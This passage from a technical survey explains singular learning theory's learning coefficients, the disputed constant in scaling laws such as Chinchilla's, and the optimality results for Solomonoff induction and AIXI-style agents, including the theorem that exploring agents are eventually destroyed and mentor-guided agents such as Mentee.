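But this model has only two parameters. Doubling the curvature in an ordinary curved direction adds 0.35 to the remainder and leaves λ unchanged. Doubling it in 145 such directions therefore adds about 50, and doubling it in a million adds about 350,000. So the remainder is bounded for each network, but no single bound holds for networks of all sizes. The critic's worry is therefore reasonable for large networks, though the errors may not be large in practice, because two solutions of the same network may have similar curvatures.

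### Losses that are only nearly singular

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The expansion uses the exact shape of the loss for infinite data, and almost any small imperfection in the network or the data destroys a singularity.

The loss u² + v²/1,000,000 is strictly a bowl, so λ is 1. With a uniform prior on the same square, the free energy grows by 0.503 per unit increase in log n at 10,000 examples, 0.75 at a million, and 1.00 at a hundred million. At 10,000 examples, the coefficient of ½ for the valley u² is therefore a better approximation than the true limit. A singular model can be a good idealisation of a loss that isn't singular if a clear gap separates the directions that matter from those that don't.

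Vaintrob doubts that real networks have such a gap. His main example is the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two others. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the exact learning coefficients for this problem. For two 10-by-10 matrices, with 200 entries in all, λ is 50 if the target has rank 10 and 42 if it has rank 2. If the target has two large singular values and eight tiny ones, 42 is the better description over a range of sample sizes. But in real weight matrices the singular values fall gradually, with the ith largest roughly proportional to i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the tenth is still 40% of the first and the hundredth is 16%, so there is no natural cut-off between large and tiny values. Vaintrob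 reports that even the power of n in the SLT prediction is then wrong, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

He also cites the mean-field calculation for modular addition, whose predictions closely matched large networks. In that calculation, each neuron adds a roughly fixed amount to the free energy, which depends on a whole distribution of weights and not on the neighbourhood of any singular point. Vaintrob accepts that the expansion is correct for large enough n, but he thinks the required n may be exponential in some power of the number of weights, which would make the theorem "true but boring" for realistic models.

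### Measuring the coefficient in trained networks

Researchers can still measure something like λ without settling this dispute. The usual method adds noise to gradient descent so that it samples weights near the trained ones with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the loss and t is typically n/log n. It then multiplies the average rise in loss by t. In a quadratic bowl with d dimensions, the average rise is d/(2t), so the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value of λ in this case.

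In work published in 2025, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used this method on a two-layer language model with about three million weights. The estimate rose by about 26 while the model learned which words commonly follow which, and by about 23 more while it learned longer phrases. It dipped slightly before the model formed the circuits that copy repeated text. Over all of training it rose by less than 60, whereas the classical coefficient for a model of this size would be about 1.5 million. The sampler explores only a small neighbourhood for a short time, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from that and how much from the network. Changes in the estimate during training are therefore easier to trust than its absolute values.

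Even a perfect sampler has a finite-size error. For the crossed valleys at t = 10,000, the estimate would be 0.41 instead of 0.5, and getting within 0.01 would require a t of about 4 × 10⁴². The method also multiplies any noise in the loss by t. If each measured loss has a random error of 0.01, averaging 1,000 measurements reduces the error to about 0.0003, but at t = 10,000 the estimate is still off by about 3, six times the true value of 0.5. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies this noise problem at the same t, using the valley and the crossed valleys as test cases because their coefficients are known.

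Nothing guarantees that the sampler has run for long enough either, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out, and tuning it takes a lot of work when the true value of λ is unknown. A sampler that starts at a minimum of the loss and stops early will underestimate λ. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the settings needed tuning before the estimates were even numerically stable.

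The best check uses deep linear networks, which have no activation function and whose coefficients are known exactly. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on such networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Samplers that adapt the step size for each weight were the most accurate. Some settings often failed to produce a number, and one comparison leaves out those that failed in 10% of runs or more. These results are good evidence that the method can work at scale when the singularity is exact. They are weaker evidence about networks with activation functions, for which theorists mostly have bounds, such as those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). An upper bound can at least show that an estimate is too high.

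### Whether a low coefficient explains generalisation

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that even if the formula were accurate and λ easy to measure, this wouldn't explain why networks do well on new data. Classical theory already guarantees good generalisation with enough data, so the puzzle is why networks generalise from small samples. With small samples, a Bayesian learner's behaviour depends on which functions its prior and architecture favour, and a low λ doesn't guarantee a simple function.

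His example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of each power of x is a product of several parameters. He claims that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than simpler polynomials that fit the data. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which was lower. The example doesn't work, because if the data include at least five different inputs, the learning coefficient λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express, and the multiplicity slightly favours those with fewer terms.

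The general point still holds, as a simpler model shows. Its prediction is (1 − b³)x², with a single parameter b. Setting b to 0 gives x², with a λ of 1/6, while setting b to 1 gives the zero function, with a λ of ½. So the more complicated function has the lower λ. Murfet accepted that such models are possible. He explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, which is different from the length of the shortest description of a function. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to SLT, called the polynomial example pathological and expected the two kinds of simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse expects that too for neural networks, but he regards it as an extra assumption that does not follow from SLT.

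Murfet then separated two questions: how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do. He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first, subject to doubts that include whether the large-n limit is appropriate. In SLT, the expected loss on new data is about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν measures how much predictions vary across the posterior. For a classical model, λ and ν are both d/2, so with 500,000 weights and 50,000 images of handwritten digits, the excess loss would be 10. Guessing among the ten digits at random gives a loss of only 2.3. If λ + ν were 500, the excess would be 0.01. The second question then becomes why λ and ν are small for real networks and real data. Murfet conceded that SLT did not answer this, and agreed that some popular accounts of SLT had led readers to think it did.

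### Bayesian posteriors and gradient training

These results describe Bayesian learners, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Skalse doesn't count this against SLT, because the two methods behave quite similarly in experiments. A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the examples even though they could have learned the general rule. Another replied that memorisation has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner would also memorise occasionally. The useful test would compare how often trained networks memorise with the posterior probability of memorisation.

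In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) treat the late stages of gradient training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, with reasonable settings, if the weights settle, they do so locally into a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior. Tempering multiplies the loss term by a constant, which has the same effect on the free energy as changing the number of examples. If the constant is 0.1, the free energy ordering of the two solutions in the table reverses at about 1.17 million examples instead of 117,000.

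Because the result is local, it doesn't determine which of the two regions training reaches. A network that enters the simpler region early may stay there long after the more accurate region has the higher posterior probability. In the 2026 exchange, SLT's defender predicted that posterior probabilities will turn out to determine much of where gradient training goes, but left showing this to future work.

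## The loss that scaling laws predict for unlimited resources

Unlike learning coefficients and infinite-width kernels, which come from theorems, the limit most often quoted for large language models comes from measurements. Researchers train models of many sizes, measure how well each predicts text, then fit a curve called a scaling law and extrapolate it. The curve's constant term is the loss it predicts for unlimited parameters (weights) and data. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as simple regularities found by observation, and list predicting them among the field's open problems.

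### A constant and two shrinking terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the logarithmic loss used in singular learning theory, averaged over the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

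L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94. On average, such a model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The constant makes up 87% of the loss.

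Hoffmann and colleagues identify the constant with the "entropy of natural text", the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. They split the loss into this minimum, the shortfall of the best network with N parameters, and the further shortfall from training on D tokens only once. These three terms add up exactly to the loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a related exact identity, in which the loss equals the entropy of the next token plus a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

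Neither identity determines how fast the shortfalls shrink. The general theory that Hoffmann and colleagues cite suggests exponents of one half, well above the fitted 0.34 and 0.28. The fitted constant equals the entropy only if both shortfalls keep falling to zero along the fitted curves. If part of a shortfall hardly changes over the measured sizes, the fitted constant will include that part as well as the entropy.

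The entropy also depends on the text and on the length of the context, since a longer context makes the next token easier to predict on average. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub but 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems, so a corpus with more code would probably have a lower floor. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, had to refit the law for a different web corpus. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) still describes the constant as the entropy of natural text, which remains even with infinite model size and data.

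### The re-estimated constant

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure. After excluding five outliers, they estimated the constant at 1.82 (standard error 0.03). Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early. They had also rounded the published exponents enough to bias the predictions.

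The table compares the two fits, using unrounded parameters, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 2.804 | 2.806 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 |
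| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The curves almost coincide around a billion parameters and then separate. The constant rose by only 7%, but the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the constant fell by almost a third, from 0.23 to 0.16. That gap estimates how much more scale could still lower the loss, and a small percentage error in the constant produces a much larger percentage error in it.

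### Why finite measurements leave the constant loose

A smaller example shows how two curves can agree on the data and disagree beyond it. Suppose the loss is 1.7 plus a term that shrinks by a fifth each time the model roughly doubles in size. Three models, each about twice as large as the last, have losses of 2.500, 2.340 and 2.212. A constant plus a power law has three free numbers, so these points determine the curve, and its constant is

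(L₁L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂),

which gives 1.7. If the middle measurement is too high by 0.01, the same formula gives 0.63. The two curves differ by no more than 0.01 at the three measured sizes, but for a model 800 times larger than the biggest one measured, they give losses of 1.75 and 1.31.

If each model is instead eight times as large as the last, the losses are 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9, and the same error moves the estimated constant only to 1.66. The excess over the constant now falls by 75% across the measurements, compared with 36% before. The Chinchilla runs are good by this standard, since each shrinking term falls by more than 80% over their range.

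Even such data are consistent with very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that matched four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, at least as well as the standard fits did. Within each set, the computation these curves predicted for reaching a target loss varied by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this range reflects poor optimisation, because the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. But on synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

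The factors are so large partly because the curves are flat. Under the re-fit, 14 times Chinchilla's computation would lower its loss by about 0.06, and 146 times by about 0.09. Forecasts of the computation needed to reach a given loss can therefore be almost useless even when forecasts of loss are fairly accurate.

Poor tuning can also bias the constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. Getting an accurate law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters took 256 trial settings at each size, and no law was visible with four. If the smallest models are badly tuned, their losses are too high and the curve seems to flatten sooner. In the first three-model example, adding 0.01 to the smallest model's loss raises the constant from 1.70 to 1.82.

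The constant and the exponent also compensate for each other. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits six Pythia language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant. Leaving the constant out changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increases the mean squared error almost tenfold. An extra free parameter always helps fit six points, but a difference this large is good evidence that the curve bends.

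But a bend doesn't prove there is a floor. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) examined 117 published curves of error against resources such as parameters or computation. The median fitted floor was 96% of the remaining error. Ignatov then simulated curves whose true floor was zero, and the same kind of fit returned floors from 1% to 98%, depending on the shape of the curve. Medical statisticians face this problem when they estimate the share of patients who are cured, because someone who has not relapsed by the end of a study may relapse later. The published curves had a median of only 11 models each and measured error rates, so the simulation doesn't refute the Chinchilla constant. But it does mean that a large fitted share, such as Chinchilla's 87%, is not itself evidence of a floor.

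The choice of formula also adds uncertainty that a standard error doesn't include. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that couples the parameter and data terms. The two had similar errors in the farthest extrapolation when fitted to one full set of runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when both were fitted to an L-shaped selection of those runs.

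### Unlimited parameters with limited data

The re-fitted law gives a loss of 1.89 for a model with unlimited parameters trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.82 if the data are unlimited too. The limit with fixed data matters more for planning if text runs short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

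A formula fitted to models with plenty of data may fail in this limit. Kim and colleagues trained each model on the same 200 million tokens of web text several times. With the usual settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one because the larger model overfitted. A formula in which loss always falls as parameters increase cannot describe this result.

They got a steadily falling loss curve by tuning the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight decay separately at each model size. The larger models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. They then tried ensembles, which average the raw output scores of several independently trained models. Because they assumed unlimited computation, they ranked the recipes by the asymptotes of their fitted curves.

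| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, best size | 3.75 | Measurement |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | Fit to four sizes |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for one model | 3.34 | Fit to ensembles of growing size |
| The same, settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | Fit to ensembles of growing size |
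| Unlimited number of models, each with unlimited parameters | 3.17 | Fit to four fitted asymptotes |

The last figure requires two limits. Kim and colleagues first let the number of models grow to infinity, and then the size of each model. They show that the order makes no difference if the loss never rises when either quantity increases, a condition that held in all their experiments with tuned weight decay.

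### Checks at finite size

Several finite results support the ranking. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than 3.43, the fitted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated that the usual recipe would need 2.09 times as much data to match their largest single model with tuned weight decay, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five such models. Estimates from the corresponding asymptotes were 2.29 and 5.17 times as much. The recipes therefore rank the same without extrapolation, though much of the ensemble's claimed advantage depends on it.

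For the single models, the extrapolation is also short. Their excess loss falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, so about 90% of it disappears between the smallest and largest models. Repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the asymptote by at most 0.02, well below the 0.09 gap between 3.43 and 3.34. But each curve has three fitted constants and only four data points. Kim and colleagues also did not run the seed test on the fits of fits behind 3.17, and they advise readers to treat the asymptotes as rough estimates.

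Comparing settings at one finite size can also lead an engineer to reject the ones that do better in the limit. The ensemble did best when its members made more passes through the data and had less weight decay than the best single model. A single 300-million-parameter model with those settings had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best one of that size. But the asymptotes, 3.27 with the ensemble's settings and 3.34 with the single model's, indicate that the order reverses in a large enough ensemble.

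The extrapolation in data is much weaker. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted laws with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and constants of 1.89 to 1.96. At those exponents, an eightfold increase in data removes only about 39% of the excess, close to the 36% in the fragile three-model example. The three recipes' constants are similar, as they should be if every recipe approaches the entropy of the text, but the data are too limited to test this. The constants also can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's 1.69 or 1.82, because the text and the tokens differ.

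### Theories of the exponents

A theory that derived the whole curve would make extrapolation safer. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) traces the power law to the many rare patterns in language. Suppose the kth most common pattern has a probability proportional to k^(−1.3), and a network learns the most common patterns first. Once it has learned K patterns, the total probability of the rest is roughly proportional to K^(−0.3), so learning ten times as many patterns halves that total. If the number of learned patterns grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.3.

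This explains only the part of the loss that shrinks. *Effective Frontiers* defines the constant as the entropy and subtracts it before the derivation, so a correct exponent would not show that the constant equals the entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also sets the constant to the entropy, but it replaces the sum of the parameter and data terms with the larger of the two. With that change, scaling one resource far beyond the other brings no benefit.

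*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presents a theory in which the constant term of a scaling law can depend on the architecture. The theory treats language as a collection of separate tasks, some of which an architecture may be unable to express at any size. If such tasks exist, the loss can level off above the entropy of the text, and a more expressive architecture can reach a lower loss. A fitted constant would then be specific to the kind of network and the kind of text used in the fit.

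### Comparing recipes and judging capability

The most common use of the Chinchilla law, dividing a fixed computing budget between parameters and data, doesn't require the constant, because adding the same number to every loss doesn't change which division is best. But an error in the constant can still lead to a worse division by distorting the other fitted numbers. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fit implies about 20. Chinchilla itself used 20, based on two other methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that recommendation robust.

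As two designs are scaled up, the shrinking terms in their predicted losses vanish, and the difference between their constants determines which design has the lower loss. To support a conclusion, this difference has to be larger than its error, which Lourie and colleagues warn grows as small mistakes compound in extrapolation. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) instead assumes a shared constant for two ways of training models on images and text, and describes it as "not a claim that our observations at finite scale identify the asymptote". It also repeats the fits with other values of the constant to see whether the estimates change.

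Measured losses put an upper bound on the entropy, because no predictor can have an average loss below the entropy on text it hasn't seen. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while the lowest loss any model achieved under the same conditions was Kimi-K2-Base's 0.638. If none of the test text was in the training data, the entropy is at most about 0.638, but we cannot tell from the measured losses whether it is close to 0.593 or far below it.

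A model trained with one recipe can also reach a lower loss than the asymptote predicted for another. Kim and colleagues predicted a loss of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size under the earlier recipe. They then trained a model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its loss was 3.36, so 3.43 was at most a limit on what the earlier recipe could achieve.

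Even the true entropy of text would not limit a model's capability. In a text that records fair coin tosses, no predictor can get below a loss of 0.69 per toss, but this doesn't restrict what else the predictor can do. Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in ability. On web text, Chinchilla's loss was only 3.5% lower than the loss of Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad set of exams correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included more of the test text, which would make the real difference in loss even smaller.

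Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. If that holds generally, loss is a sound way to rank recipes on a fixed corpus. But researchers still have to train a model to a given loss to find out what it can do, and in earlier work by Lourie and others, as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

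## Agents proved optimal in the long run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor whose average loss approaches the entropy, the lowest possible value, for any source a computer program can simulate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this predictor into an agent called AIXI, and theorists have since looked for agents that eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. This is harder than prediction because an agent can do permanent damage while it is still learning.

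### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, one that can simulate any other, produces output starting with the string x when its program is generated by coin tosses. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs get a high probability. The method predicts the next bit after x by comparing M for the two possible continuations.

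Let μ(x) be the true probability of x, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Random tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−K), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K)μ(x) for every string. The total logarithmic loss of M therefore exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most K bits, however long the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives Solomonoff's own bound, which is that the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities have an expected sum over all time of at most K ln 2. If the source has a program of 1,000 bits, the expected sum is at most 693, and the expected average over the first million steps is below 0.0007.

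Most convergence theorems for Bayesian learners give no such number. Even with the bound, we can't tell when the errors will come. A short program can generate a string of zeros that changes to ones at step 10¹⁰⁰, and M will assign almost all its probability to another zero when the change comes. Chernov and colleagues point out that nothing useful can be said about a universal predictor's accuracy at a particular step, whereas the typical error for independent draws from one distribution shrinks as 1/√n.

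The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose each observation is the same picture of 512 by 512 random coloured pixels. The shortest program has to contain the picture, so K is about 6.3 million bits, yet any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Chernov and colleagues prove a better bound for this case. It replaces K with the length of the shortest program for the source given the data so far, plus a small term for the number of observations, so the bound falls to a constant after one picture.

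### A constant of a billion bits

K depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the computer changes K by at most a constant. If the change adds a billion bits to K, the bound on total squared error rises by 693 million. Giving probability one half to a bit that is certain adds ½ to the total, so this bound alone allows about 1.4 billion more such predictions. For a deterministic sequence, the bound on logarithmic loss is tighter. Each such prediction adds one bit of loss, so that bound allows a billion more.

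With a badly chosen universal computer, the predictor can use up the whole billion. Suppose the computer reads the first billion bits of its program as a mask, runs the rest on an ordinary universal computer, and flips each output bit where the mask has a 1. It is still universal, because a mask of zeros changes nothing. But random masks make all strings of a billion bits equally likely, so even after 999 million zeros, the predictor gives a probability of one half that the next bit is zero. The predictor starts learning only after the mask runs out, and the first billion bits don't help it predict the rest.

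Defenders answer that the choice of computer stops mattering with enough data, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the convergence to the true probabilities as rapid. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts that the predictors for any two computers almost surely converge on each other. But after ten zeros, the shorter program on one computer may be the one that prints zeros forever, while on another it may be the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The theory gives no reason to prefer the first computer.

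Averaging over computers instead of choosing one still requires a choice of weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the computers themselves and proves that, if that prior includes all the universal ones, the result is the same class of priors as before. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive natural weights from how easily each computer simulates the others, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

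### Why approximations lose the guarantee

No program can compute M, and an argument by Hilary Putnam from 1963 shows that every computable approximation to M fails forever on some computable sequence, although M fails on none. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor never does better on this sequence than random guessing.

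Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that an approximation to the ideal predictor M loses the one property that made M attractive, its universal reliability. An approximation can learn more sequences with a larger computing budget, but it can't learn them all with any finite budget. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal computer and budget, so the advice to approximate M doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

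Neth uses Putnam's argument to argue that two common defences conflict. One is that the choice of computer does not matter in the long run, because the predictors converge. The other is that the predictors, though incomputable, can be approximated. But two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences. The convergence theorem then does not apply, and the approximations' forecasts may even move towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

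The argument that bounds the loss of M also works for any weighted mixture of predictors, including a finite and computable one. The loss of a mixture of 1,000 equally weighted predictors is at most 10 bits more than that of the best of them, on every sequence and at every length. But someone has to choose the 1,000 predictors, and Solomonoff's universal prior was meant to avoid that kind of assumption.

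### AIXI and its priors

AIXI treats an environment as a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It weights all such programs much as Solomonoff's predictor does and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit regardless of its forecast.

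*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can make AIXI follow a poor policy. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, the prior can include an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose this environment has 99% of the weight. While the agent follows the policy, the environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so the weight never falls. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of deviating is at most about 0.01, and AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

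The universal computer behind this "dogmatic" prior needs only about seven extra bits to run the programs of the ordinary one. Those seven bits raise the bound on errors for Solomonoff's predictor by about seven, but they can make AIXI lose nearly all the reward it could have obtained. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can keep to a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing gets half right. Only an agent that values nothing but the next reward is immune, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

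Leike and Hutter also use a mask to scramble the agent's actions instead of the output. An agent with a finite lifetime then assigns every action the same value throughout its life. They concede that the computer in this construction is unnatural, because none of its programs is shorter than the agent's lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that keeps AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from acting at all.

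These constructions undermine the earlier proofs that AIXI is optimal. One earlier result is that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because for any rival there is an environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival where they first differ. Another result is that AIXI has the highest weighted average reward over all environments, but this holds only for the weights AIXI uses. With other weights, its score can be close to the minimum.

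### Optimal from here on

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed a standard that does not depend on the prior. It is based on the gap, at each step, between the discounted reward the agent can expect and what the best policy could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero in every environment, which permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare.

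| Standard, over all computable environments | Agents that meet it |
|---|---|
| No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every agent |
| Highest average reward under a universal prior | AIXI, if the prior is its own |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Thompson sampling, BayesExp |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Inq, if its horizon is bounded |

Some theorists conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, but Laurent Orseau showed that it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate why with a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky action either gives 0 for ever, with prior probability ½, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then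 on. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, testing the risky action once is worth the lost reward. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the risky action will ever give a reward is 1/103 under the example's prior, and another test is worth at most 0.46, against 0.5 for the safe action. So the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts to give 1 at step 200, the agent gets half the available reward from then on.

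The agents in the last two rows of the table avoid this by exploring more than they would if they only maximized estimated reward. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn a lot. In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq meets it, but leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can.

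### Destroyed or incapacitated

Asymptotic optimality has a serious defect as a standard for agents that can do lasting damage. It compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, however the agent got there. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.9 at every step until it presses a button, after which no policy can get more than 0.1. If it presses the button and then receives 0.1 at every step, it is acting optimally from then on. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition despite any finite loss, and even despite a permanent loss if it can no longer undo it.

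The definition also requires endless exploration. Cohen and colleagues prove that in an environment where no agent can get near-maximal reward for ever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent had jumped off a cliff a hundred times and then decided never to do so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but rewards the next jump with maximal reward for ever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and it can't tell the two environments apart without jumping.

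If each try destroys the agent with a probability of at least one in a thousand, it survives 1,000 tries with probability at most 0.37 and 10,000 with probability at most 0.00005. The theorem is therefore that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call its becoming inaccessible incapacitation, because they argue that a capable agent in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents.

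"Incapacitated" is too strong a word for some of the cases it covers. An event counts as inaccessible if there is no recurring, recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would bring it about with at least some fixed probability. In a world that becomes steadily safer, an event could be inaccessible to an agent whose abilities are all intact.

The theorem is also a limit result, so it gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent that does nothing for ten billion steps and then switches to Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal whenever Inq is, and the theorem implies nothing about those first ten billion steps. It does show that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous environment, because an agent that achieved it would eventually be destroyed. This makes AIXI's failure to keep exploring look more sensible, as Cohen and colleagues say.

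### Regret and the need for a mentor

Regret is the total reward that the best policy would have collected from the first step, minus the agent's total. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step goes to zero, and the agent can't have fallen into a trap that permanently lowers its average reward. But no agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to nothing, with no way back. An agent that picks a door at random has an expected regret of n/2 after n steps, whichever door is the good one, and any other rule does worse in one of the two cases.

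Most theorists assume that every mistake is reversible, or formally that the agent can reach every state from every other (ergodicity). Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm relying on this assumption may fail catastrophically in a world where some mistakes can't be undone. In some settings, explicit bounds are possible. For example, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounds the number of steps at which an agent falls short of optimal by more than a given amount, for certain classes of deterministic environments.

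Vanessa Kosoy's solution is to give the agent a mentor. In her setting, the agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, and the mentor has a positive probability of taking the best action in each state. The agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Under these assumptions, its total regret is finite. The number of demonstrations the agent needs depends heavily on the mentor's probability of taking the best action. If the mentor takes it one time in a hundred, the agent has a more than 99% chance of seeing it within 500 demonstrations in that state. If the mentor takes it one time in a million, 500 demonstrations would almost certainly not be enough.

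Real environments rarely return to exactly the same state, so Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for general computable environments. It hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. If its horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. This guarantee is again about the limit, but a careful mentor makes the learning phase safer because the mentor does all the deliberate exploring. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

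### Logical induction

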